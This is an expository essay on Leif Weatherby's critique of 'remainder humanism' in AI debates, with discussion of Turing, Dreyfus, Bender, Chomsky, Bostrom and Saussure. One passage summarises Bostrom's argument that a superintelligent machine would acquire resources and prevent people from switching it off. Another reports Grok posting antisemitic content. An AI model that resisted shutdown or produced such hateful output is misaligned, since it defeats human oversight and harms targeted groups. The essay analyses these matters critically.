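# Leif Weatherby's critique of "remainder humanism" in debates about AI

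## What "remainder humanism" means, and the older claims about what machines cannot do

"Remainder humanism" is Leif Weatherby's critical term for the habit, in debates about artificial intelligence, of defending what is human by pointing to whatever machines still lack or do less genuinely than people. Weatherby teaches German at New York University and directs its Digital Theory Lab. In *Language Machines* (2025), a work of literary theory about programs such as ChatGPT, he argues that these programs produce culture and do not simulate thinking, and that humanities scholars misread them because they are busy dividing the human from the machine.

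In June 2025 Robin Manley, a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley, asked Weatherby what "remainder humanism" meant. He described it as arguing that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly." He compared the result to the American folk ballad of John Henry, a railway labourer who races a steam drill through rock with his hammer, wins, and dies of the effort. John Henry's victory shows only that one man beat one drill, and the next drill will be faster. Weatherby aims the charge equally at sceptics such as the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky, at AI's boosters, and at the circle around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fear superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work). Giving up remainder humanism, he adds, means no longer letting the supposed difference between humans and machines direct the whole inquiry, and does not require believing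 that the two are the same.

The debate is about large language models, or LLMs. Developers make one by running text through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Weatherby told Manley that the total was approaching 10 trillion. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book by the blogger deontologistics, gives the example "Beware of the", after which "dog" is likely and "step" is possible. Training then adjusts the connection strengths to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A mechanism called attention relates tokens across long stretches of text, so a word many pages back can change these probabilities. To write, the program picks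 a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers usually train the network further to make it helpful and safe, but nobody gives it a grammar or a dictionary, and its connection strengths stay fixed while people chat with it.

### Inability and authenticity

Weatherby's formula combines two claims that need different answers. An inability claim is that machines cannot do something, or cannot do it to a human standard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) made one in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, where he placed the use of ordinary language among activities "totally intractable" for digital computers. An authenticity claim is that machines do something, but not truly. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a well-known example in a 1949 lecture, when he said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet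 "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted this passage in order to answer it.

A single program that does x refutes the claim that no machine can do x. Jefferson's claim cannot be refuted this way, because he allows that a machine might write a sonnet and asks what produced it. To answer him, someone would need to explain what feeling is and then provide evidence about whether the machine has any.

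Authenticity claims still have substance. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. But anyone who makes such a claim needs to explain why the missing ingredient matters to x, and a machine's performance can indirectly weaken that explanation. For example, if a critic held that sonnets need feeling because nothing else could produce a good one, that reason fails once a program produces a good one.

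### Turing on "you will never make one do X"

Readers know Turing's paper mostly for the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questions alone. In much of the rest, Turing replies to objections. One objector accepts everything that machines can already do but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. The examples of X that Turing collected include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

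Turing wrote that people usually offer no support for these statements, and he suspected that they rest on careless induction. A man has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each good for one narrow job, and he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the familiar limits to small memory. He thought the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour was just a complaint about storage, and until shortly before he wrote, machines with room for even a thousand digits had been very rare. His reply removes one bad reason for believing that machines can't do some X, but it doesn't show that there are no good reasons.

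In 1950, Turing had already described the retreat that Weatherby complains of. When someone describes a method by which a machine could do something on the list, Turing wrote, the objector is seldom impressed, because the method is mechanical and so seems "rather base". He concluded that many of these inability claims were Jefferson's argument in disguise. He found the same pattern in the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him constantly, he said, but he expected the critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of Turing's own mind and did the machine no credit.

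Turing's reply to Jefferson himself was weaker. He argued that if the only proof of thought is to feel oneself thinking, then nobody can be sure that other people think either, and that we avoid this problem by a polite convention that everyone does. But people have reasons to believe that others have feelings, such as having the same kind of body and brain, and these reasons do not apply to a computer. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but thought his own question could be answered without solving that mystery.

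### Dreyfus on rules, know-how and the body

Weatherby told Manley that Dreyfus's work did most to encourage the habit. The blame is only partly fair, given what Dreyfus was arguing against.

Turing had considered the objection that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule for a red light and a rule for a green one, but not know what to do when a fault shows both together. Turing agreed that no one could write a complete set of such rules of conduct, but replied that behaviour might still follow laws of nature. Dreyfus was arguing against researchers who thought they could write the rules down and run them on a computer.

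In his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus argued that understanding language is circular. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words whose meanings depend on their own contexts. A machine that can handle only definite items would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any. People avoid the circle because they can leave a word as vague as the occasion allows, a capacity Dreyfus named ambiguity tolerance. He thought that digital programs also lacked people's background awareness of a whole situation and their ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. He pointed out that someone betting on a horse might need to know that the jockey had just fought with the owner, and that no finite list of factors would cover every such case. Papert (1968), a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute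 of Technology (MIT), wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He answered that human bettors miss such things too, and that Dreyfus was asking machines for an infallibility that no person has.

The later and better version of the argument is based on skill. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) held that common sense is mostly know-how that people have through their bodies, feelings and dealings with others. Programmers had treated it as a stock of facts, and he thought it hopeless to spell all of it out for a machine. His brother Stuart filled a gap in the argument by describing how people learn. A beginner at chess follows rules about controlling the centre and the value of the pieces. With experience, the player starts to see whole situations, and a grandmaster simply thinks of the right move. Dreyfus argued that the expert need not still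 be following the beginner's rules unconsciously, just as an adult cyclist does not ride on invisible training wheels.

Dreyfus called his target GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning programs that work by applying explicit rules to symbols. Later events supported his criticism of it. Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was among the hardest science had ever taken on. Programs could not follow children's stories because they lacked a four-year-old's common sense, and during the 1980s researchers began to leave for neural networks. This account is Dreyfus's own, so it calls for some caution, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing opponent, gave him much the same credit. Appearing with Dreyfus on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer in May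 1997, Dennett said that the most interesting work in AI had moved to robots with bodies, largely for Dreyfus's reasons.

Dreyfus was therefore doing more than defending a human remainder. He opened the 1965 report by complaining about moralists and theologians who claim that no machine could love or make moral choices but don't say what sort of machine they mean. He asked instead about simple things, such as playing games and reading sentences. Even Papert, who conceded almost nothing to him, read him as asking mainly what machines could do, not whether they had an inner life. Dreyfus also exempted machines that worked like brains from his criticism.

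However, he later changed his claim. In 1965 he contended that machines with the needed flexibility "could not be digital computers". By 1992 he was welcoming neural networks, which researchers simulate on digital computers. He explained that a computer running such a simulation is not following rules about symbols. His objection now applied to a kind of program rather than to digital computers themselves, so the 1965 claim no longer held as worded.

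### What chess did to the claim

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked the prediction in 1965. He reported that the program by Simon and his colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". About two years later Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence underneath, he protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

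Thirty years later Dreyfus was still protesting that he had been misrepresented. On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by two games to one with three draws. On the NewsHour the next evening, Dennett said that sceptics would now move the goalposts, and that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus denied this and insisted he had said from the start that chess was a formal game which a computer could in principle play at championship level.

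The 1965 report partly supports each of them. Dreyfus classed chess as formal in principle, and the sentence about amateur chess describes the programs of the day. But he also argued that chess has too many possible continuations for a machine to count them all out, that any shortcut requires the human tolerance of ambiguity, and that a digital machine without it would either play crudely or get stuck in a loop. He thought such games might yield to programming "to only a small extent", and added that "the boundary is near". A reader who accepted this in 1965 would not have expected Deep Blue to win. Papert identified the gap in the argument in 1968, when he asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and Deep Blue later won in large part by calculating very fast.

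Other people had more to retract, or restated their view more openly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told his AI students that machines would need many more years to challenge the best players. He also remarked on how many people were now rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. Some had begun making such arguments before the defeat. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," in a newspaper article from when a computer champion was still only expected, which Yergin (2005) reposted to a computer chess forum. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

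Not all of these claims clearly count as remainder humanism. Weatherby's complaint fits best where a critic keeps the conclusion that people are special and names a new thing machines cannot do each time they manage the old one. Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind about chess, because he had learned from the machine that chess can be played without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Changing his mind once is just learning, but it would become remainder humanism if he did the same with every later ability. Searle's claim was about authenticity, and it was not a reaction to the chess result, since he had already argued against mechanical thought in a 1992 book.

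At the end of the broadcast, Dennett challenged Dreyfus to name some tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT, would never be able to do, and to promise not to complain afterwards that the robot had done them in the wrong style. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, he also called ordinary conversation with computers "not in principle impossible" and doubted only that then-current techniques would lead to it.

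Dreyfus died in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. LLMs do not refute what he said on television, because they are neural networks and do not run on hand-written rules of language. They do weaken his argument from the body, at least as a claim about performance, since they write fluently without a body. In 1992 he left open whether such networks could be intelligent or would stall as the rule-based programs had. A follower of his who denies that ChatGPT understands language has to either find a fault in networks that Dreyfus did not find or say only that it does not "truly" understand.

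## The charge against sceptics, boosters and people who fear superintelligence, 2020 to 2024

Weatherby told Manley that the old way of defending human language "hit a dead end" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A program could now write fluent, conversational prose, so anyone who wanted to reserve language for humans had to say what the program still lacked. Weatherby writes in his book, as quoted by deontologistics, that remainder humanism "establishes a moving yet allegedly bright line between human and machine". If the charge applies, the line should have moved as machines improved, and it should separate humans from machines, not one kind of program from another.

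The people Weatherby accuses agree on very little. In *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, a long essay on his book, REINCANTAMENTO writes that Weatherby finds the same reflex in the sceptics and in those who fear superintelligence. He calls it a "sentimental semantics", which places meaning wherever we would like it to come from.

### Emily Bender and communicative intent

Weatherby told Manley that Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, "retreats" to the view that the essence of language is the speaker's intent. He presents this as a reaction to ChatGPT, but Bender and Alexander Koller published the view in *Climbing towards NLU* in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

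Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. One expression can convey different intents. "It's cold in here" may be a remark about the weather or a request to shut the window, and a listener understands it by working out which. The text that trains a language model contains expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that learning from it "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

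Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, and they expect the octopus not to know how to respond, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

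The story's inability claim is that the octopus will give itself away. Chatbots can now discuss coconut catapults sensibly, but they have read about coconuts and levers in a vast number of texts, while the octopus has read only two people's messages. The story's authenticity claim is that even a good answer would involve no grasp of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. If meaning connects language to a reality outside language, a system that deals only with language cannot reach it, however well it performs. The same paper criticises other researchers for citing the proof as if it showed a fault in the models of the time that better engineering might fix.

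Bender and Koller also did not draw a line between humans and machines, because their 2020 argument was about systems trained on text alone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) changes their octopus story so that the cable also carries images, sound and sensor readings, and suggests that the octopus's difficulty might then be the practical one of getting enough data. It reads Bender and Koller as allowing that such data could make a difference. Many current chatbots learn from images and sound, so the 2020 argument does not directly cover them.

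Other researchers also disputed the role of intent before ChatGPT. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that Bender and Koller's picture requires a little person inside the head who first has intents and then operates a language generator to express them. But it concedes that a language model has no will of its own and writes only when prompted, so the intent usually comes from the human operator. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gathers evidence that similar semantic structure appears in models of text and images, and also in audio data and neural signals. If this is right, the statistics of text carry some information about the world that the octopus never saw. That weakens the claim that text contains only form, though it does not give the octopus intentions.

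The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper with a more practical purpose, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, but seems coherent because people can't help reading it as they would a person's words. They thought this apparent coherence was dangerous because nobody is accountable for the text. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

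Weatherby objects that this critique denies that the programs have language, then credits them with an almost mystical power to produce bad meanings. But the paper's explanation is that readers supply the meaning themselves. The translation case fits this explanation well, because the software could cause the arrest without any intent once the police assumed that the man had one.

The parrots paper's claim that language models have no model of the reader's mind now looks too strong. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models represent what a user wants. The researchers took sixty objects and wrote messages in which a user wanted either just to share the object or to have it criticised, with eight wordings for each intent. Both messages about an object ended in the same words, so only the opening revealed the intent. The researchers trained a probe, a simple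 classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the intents apart, and tested it on wordings not used in training. They concluded that models represent the user's intent more reliably than they act on it. Such a program has at least a rudimentary model of the other person's mind. The experiment does not address whether it has any intent of its own.

Bender has not reserved intent for people either. In slides for a conference talk, Bender (2024) asked whether computers can have communicative intent. She listed some intents for an old kind of flight-booking program, which asks for travel details because its database needs them. For ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, she found the intent "tenuous" and too far removed from what its sentences meant. For a rule-based question-answering system, she thought the intent was probably best understood as that of a group of people.

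Bender's present position is even further from a contest between humans and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) declines to define the term because she thinks it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She distrusts definitions based on likeness to humans, and asks whether a system counts as AI when it does one thing that only people could do before, or only when it can do everything they can.

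Bender is a humanist in a broader sense. She gave a lecture in February 2026 called *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, and in an earlier talk (Bender 2024) she described the retort "aren't people just stochastic parrots too?" as inherently dehumanizing, because it casts doubt on the other person's agency. But in both she is defending a view about how people should treat each other, which does not depend on people being better than machines at anything.

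Weatherby's charge fits Bender best when she moves from a theory of meaning to a claim about how well LLMs perform. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. But the toy's answers don't depend on the question, while an LLM's depend closely on it and are right far more often than random answers would be. Even if the program doesn't mean what it writes, chance doesn't explain its accuracy.

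### Chomsky and the grammar in the mind

Weatherby complains that Chomsky has been saying since 1957 that language is really cognition, not words. If so, Chomsky's position has not changed, and it is hard to see how it can be a remainder in the book's sense.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) contrast ChatGPT with a child learning to speak. They say a child quickly builds a grammar from little speech, using an innate "operating system", while ChatGPT takes in hundreds of terabytes of data and works out the most probable response. They argue that such a program can describe an apple falling, or predict that it will fall, but cannot explain that it would not have fallen without gravity. They also say that the program learns real languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire.

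Their example from syntax is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They suggest that a program may well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that he ate something. They report no test of this, although one of them had been questioning ChatGPT about Mars and they printed the exchange. (Weatherby says that the essay reuses examples from Chomsky's 1957 book, *Syntactic Structures*, without adjustment, but the most famous of them does not appear.)

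The Mars exchange is weak evidence as well. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and it listed arguments on both sides and said that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. Watumull and his co-authors saw this as moral indifference caused by a lack of intelligence. But a few paragraphs earlier they had written that ChatGPT's programmers restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions. A refusal that programmers built in is not much evidence of what the program is unable to do.

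Chomsky's 1957 argument was against statistical models in general. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is also ungrammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he reasoned that any statistical model would reject both as equally remote from the language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take this argument as the starting point of Chomsky's school of linguistics and ask how much of it survives.

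Part of it does, because a sentence's probability doesn't measure whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common.

A fairer test holds everything constant except the grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", but a model that had learned only which words often appear side by side might predict "is", because "cabinet" is singular. GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in all but a few such sentences, while people produce the right verb about 85% of the time. So a statistical model can learn a rule that connects distant words, the kind of structure Chomsky's followers had said such models could not find.

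In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, directly tested the 2023 essay's claim about impossible languages. They trained small GPT-2 models on versions of English altered to follow rules unlike those of any human language. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English.

Linguists still disagree about what such results mean. The article drew 25 commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald replied to them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). Johan Bolhuis and colleagues had called the models "useless for linguistics", because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words, while human language depends on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a program trained on strings may still come to represent something deeper, just as children learn more than sounds from the sounds they hear.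 They cited two experiments in which researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions. In 2018 the networks learned a shortcut based on word order, but in 2025 networks trained on the same data with a different training objective learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Futrell and Mahowald now find it "hard to maintain" that the leading models understand no language at all. More cautious commentators, such as Philip Resnik, accept that the models behave impressively but doubt that this reveals how people process language, since a model might match human behaviour by quite different means.

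Some of the other tests do seem to raise the standard that models must meet. Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked models to pretend that "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and "to please", and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who admit to picking an unusually fanciful example, were not sure of the answer themselves. They judged the answers from newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude linguistically excellent. Such a test requires much more than the 1957 challenge, which was to tell a sentence from a jumble of words.

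The charge fits Chomsky himself less well. He placed language in the mind to explain how people know grammar and how children acquire it, and his theory would make sense in a world without computers. The 2023 essay also accepts that machines may one day match human minds, but not while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Dreyfus similarly limited his objection to one kind of program.

Even so, the essay often fits Weatherby's description. It refers to "true intelligence" three times, each time naming something ChatGPT supposedly lacks, from causal explanation to moral thinking. The better complaint about Chomsky is that he kept drawing the same line between humans and machines after evidence about grammar had started to count against it.

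### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the "tiny patch"

Boosters and the people Weatherby calls doomers both expect machines to surpass people, though boosters look forward to it and doomers fear it. Neither group insists that humans will always be better at something, so it seems strange to call them humanists of any kind.

Weatherby's explanation is that they, too, have subtracted what machines can do from what people can do, and found almost nothing left. He told Manley that they accept that machines are better at everything and then ask what to do with "our tiny patch of remaining earth". They still think in terms of a comparison between people and machines, which he believes keeps them from looking at how the actual programs work.

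This does not describe the argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). He began from the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might have almost any goal, even a pointless one such as making paperclips. Acquiring resources and stopping people from switching it off would help the machine achieve almost any goal, so it would have reasons to do both. If it were far more capable than people, they might be unable to prevent this. The danger comes from the machine's goals and abilities and does not depend on it hating humans. A critical essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the same interpretation of Bostrom, that the machine would seem ruthless only because people stood in the way of its objectives.

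Bostrom states the argument conditionally. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he explains that he wanted to draw attention to what would follow if AI research achieved its original ambition, which he thinks would arguably be the most important event in human history and could bring an existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point about goals in 2008, when he wrote that an AI need not love or hate people to use their atoms for something else. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

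Someone could accept all of this and still believe that humans have no special abilities. The argument does depend on the value judgement that human extinction would be terrible, but that judgement doesn't rest on anything that machines lack, just as people who want to save a rare frog don't think it can outperform them.

Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is closer to what Weatherby describes. It asks what people would live for if machines could do all useful work better than they could, which is nearly the question about the tiny patch. Yet several of Bostrom's answers, such as pleasure and activities people value for their own sake, do not require anyone to do anything better than a machine.

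Weatherby also says that superintelligence is not emerging and that the mathematics behind the fear of it is "utterly incorrect", though he doesn't tell Manley which mathematics he means. If he is right, these are serious errors of forecasting and calculation, but a person can make them without defining the human by a remainder. He names no boosters in that answer, and the charge of remainder humanism would fit only some of them. It fits a booster who promises that people will keep the jobs that need a human touch, but not one who expects machines to take those jobs too.

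### Gopnik on imitation and innovation

The charge is harder to apply to Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn. She calls LLMs a "cultural technology". The literary scholar Ted Underwood explains that such technologies transmit and enact patterns of behaviour, and gives libraries, the printing press and language as examples. This is close to Weatherby's view that LLMs produce culture. But Gopnik adds that LLMs imitate, while children also innovate.

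She made the case with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in a 2023 paper whose subtitle refers to what children can do that the models "cannot (yet)". One of their problems was to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot with a round base works better, and seeing this means finding a new use for a familiar object. The "yet" makes this a claim about inability that new models could refute. It would become remainder humanism only if the researchers responded to each success by a model with a harder task.

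In the book, Weatherby criticises the three psychologists for treating cognition as the source of real creativity and culture as mere transmission. He thinks nobody can separate the two so cleanly. There are also historical reasons to be cautious about the word "imitate". Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, connects these comparisons to an older notion that animals and formerly colonised people only imitate "correct" language.

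Weatherby was much friendlier to Gopnik on the radio. In Write On! Radio's interview *Leif Weatherby* (2025), broadcast that July, he said that he and Gopnik "broadly agree" and that he really liked her distinction between human cognition, which can create something, and these systems, which can imitate. He added that the systems imitate so vast a body of culture that the results can still surprise us. This softens the contrast but keeps it, and if the contrast makes Gopnik a remainder humanist, it is difficult to see why the label would not apply to him.

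In the same interview he made his own predictions about the limits of AI. He did not expect it to produce a great novel without a human author, and although he granted that it could solve "generic math problems", he did not think it would solve more serious ones. New programs could refute both predictions, as Deep Blue refuted the doubts about chess.

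## The 2025 argument: why the defence fails and what should replace it

Weatherby may be right that the defence is bad even if he has mislabelled some people. In his book and his 2025 interviews, he gives four arguments against it and proposes a theory of language to replace it.

### Four arguments against guarding the line

The most familiar argument is that the supposedly clear line between human and machine keeps moving. Someone who has already conceded chess and fluent prose to machines has reason to doubt the next boundary too. This is a fair argument from track record, but it only works against claims that machines can't do something. Jefferson's 1949 demand that a sonnet come from felt emotion has not changed, and neither has Bender and Koller's 2020 thesis about text and intent. Past retreats also don't prove that every limit will be overcome, so each proposed limit still needs its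 own examination.

Even if the line did stay put, Weatherby would still object that a remainder doesn't describe what people are. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, reads him as rejecting any idea of the human that is "negatively defined" against the systems around us. Ted Underwood, in an endorsement of Weatherby's book, describes the same mistake as treating the human essence as "the shrinking negative space left by technology". Such a definition makes facts about people depend on facts about engineering. If being human means doing what machines can't, then playing chess at Kasparov's level stopped being part of being human when Deep Blue beat him, although people had not changed.

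Few people in this debate really define the human this way, though anyone who does has no good answer. Dreyfus had a positive account of skill and Chomsky has one of grammar, and both used the computer as a contrast. We can learn from a contrast without treating it as a definition, just as doctors have learned a lot about healthy memory from patients who lost theirs.

Weatherby also thinks that critics who call machine text meaningless can't explain the harm it does. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic conspiracy theories, denied the Holocaust and identified with Hitler. On Write On! Radio that month, Weatherby used the episode to illustrate his view that a program can be ideological without being conscious. His tentative explanation did not depend on what Grok intended. He suggested that xAI had given it an instruction meant to make it "anti-woke",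 that users had flooded the responses it was learning from, and that it was also consulting Musk's posts.

The parrots paper says that readers supply the meaning, but this does not explain why readers found hatred of Jews in Grok's posts and not something else. The obvious reason is that the words already had meanings in English. If a pet parrot shouts a slur at a guest, the guest hears a slur, even though the parrot means nothing by it. A critic who separates what words mean from what a speaker means by them can explain the harm, but can no longer call the text meaningless. Weatherby's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that the text is meaningless. It does not challenge the claim that the program has no intent, which he accepts.

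Last, he argues that guarding the line gets in the way of research. He told Manley that the bright line keeps both sides "from looking at language as such", so they still treat its essence as either intent or reference (the relation between a word and the thing it stands for). The evidence for this is mixed. Chomsky and his co-authors reported no tests in their 2023 essay, but their claim about impossible languages led Kallini and colleagues to run one. Some literary scholars also took an early interest. In November 2019 Rita Raley, in *In the Wake of Ovid's Unicorn*, asked a conference how to teach reading and writing after the success of large language models, and presented a reply written by one.

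Weatherby's own history of the subject makes the charge even less plausible. As deontologistics and REINCANTAMENTO recount it, Chomsky's followers pushed structuralism out of linguistics, and the philosopher Jacques Derrida then taught literary scholars to distrust the study of closed systems of signs. Both happened decades before ChatGPT, so defending the line between humans and machines can't be why humanities scholars stopped studying language, though it might have kept them from returning to it.

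### Saussure and meaning by difference

Weatherby writes that we get rid of remainder humanism only by abandoning "reference-first language", the idea that words are above all labels for things and that everything else in language rests on this labelling. He does not propose a better place for the line. His alternative to reference-first language starts from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* was published posthumously in 1916.

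Saussure described a word as a sign that pairs a form, such as the sound of "tree", with a concept rather than with any actual tree. Only convention joins the two, which is why the French say *arbre* and Germans say *Baum*. Neither has any content on its own. Listeners recognise "tree" because it sounds different from "free" and "three", and the concept has its boundaries because English also has "bush" and "shrub".

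Saussure used "value" to mean a sign's place among all the other signs. The French use *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers have "sheep" and "mutton". *Mouton* and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but "sheep" has a narrower value because "mutton" covers the meat.

Many engineers hold a view that sounds similar. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", and on this distributional view a researcher can work out a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. Saussure's view, which Weatherby calls the differential hypothesis, reverses the order. As REINCANTAMENTO explains, the whole system comes first and gives each word its value. On this view, a word's usual neighbours result from its value. For example, "sheep" seldom follows "roast" because English has "mutton".

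Word2Vec, a program that Google researchers introduced in 2013, shows how relations alone could store meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. The table below gives each word two invented numbers, one for being royal and one for being male. A real system uses hundreds of numbers per word, and they don't come with labels.

| Word | Royal, male | With 5 added to each |
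|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (6, 6) |
| man | (0, 1) | (5, 6) |
| woman | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (6, 5) |

Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives a royal number of 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 and a male number of 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is queen. With the larger numbers, the sums are 6 − 5 + 5 = 6 and 6 − 6 + 5 = 5, and the result, (6, 5), is again queen. The answer is the same even though every number has changed, because only the differences between words matter. deontologistics adds that two networks that start from different random numbers and learn from the same texts tend to arrive at the same relative values.

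These relations also preserve the prejudices in the texts. Weatherby recalled on Write On! Radio that the engineers were delighted by "queen" and then dismayed when a similar sum gave something like "housewife", though he wasn't sure of the exact example.

Word2Vec is good evidence that a system of relations can hold much of what we call meaning. But it does not favour Saussure over Firth, because the program learns all its relations from neighbouring words. It also doesn't show that words lack reference. If a printer shifts every town on a map five centimetres to the right, the distances between the towns stay the same and the map still represents the same country.

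Saussure's theory makes Weatherby's own objection to a negative definition of the human harder to state. If words have their values only through differences, then "human" has its value partly through its difference from "machine". Weatherby could answer that Saussure was describing words, not the things they name. He could add that "human" also differs from "animal", "god" and thousands of other words, while remainder humanists define the human by a single difference.

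### Jakobson's poetic function and the four-horned unicorn

Word2Vec could relate words to each other but could not write. To explain how LLMs write, Weatherby turns to the linguist Roman Jakobson, who distinguished six functions of language. One is to refer to things. Another, the poetic function, is to draw attention to the form of the language itself. Jakobson's example was the campaign slogan "I like Ike", whose effect depends at least as much on its sound as on what it states.

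Jakobson contrasted poetry with language about language. In a sentence such as "mare is the female of the horse", a speaker uses a sequence of words to state an equivalence, whereas a poet uses equivalences, such as rhyme and rhythm, to build the sequence. If one line ends in "moon", the next may end in "June" because it rhymes.

Weatherby thinks LLMs constantly do something similar when the attention mechanism relates the parts of a text to one another. He calls the resulting pattern a "poetic heat map", in which likely words "show up hot, like on a weather map". Because the program first learns how a text relates to itself, he concludes that it "grounds all other functions in the poetic" and that reference emerges later. In a passage Farrell quotes, Weatherby suggests that LLM should stand for "large literary machine".

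A 2019 sample from OpenAI's model GPT-2 caught Weatherby's attention. OpenAI had given the model an opening in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English in a remote Andean valley, and GPT-2 continued it as a science news report. In the report, the scientist named the animals Ovid's Unicorn "after their distinctive horn", but the next sentence called them "four-horned, silver-white unicorns". Weatherby told Write On! Radio that he saw a "genre machine". Earlier programs had managed a paragraph at best, but this one had imitated a whole kind of article, including quotations from scientists. OpenAI's label on the sample mentions ten tries, so GPT-2 did not write this well every time.

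GPT-2's story gets the genre right but makes a mistake about the word "unicorn", which, unlike the names of other horned animals, means a creature with exactly one horn. The mistake isn't about a fact in the world, since there are no unicorns, so the story doesn't show an LLM getting genre right before fact, as Weatherby's theory predicts. The mistake would also be surprising if an LLM learned the differences between words before anything else. The story is better evidence that a program can pick up the manner of a genre while still getting single words wrong. Getting from "unicorn" to "one horn" takes a small inference, and deontologistics thinks the book neglects inference.

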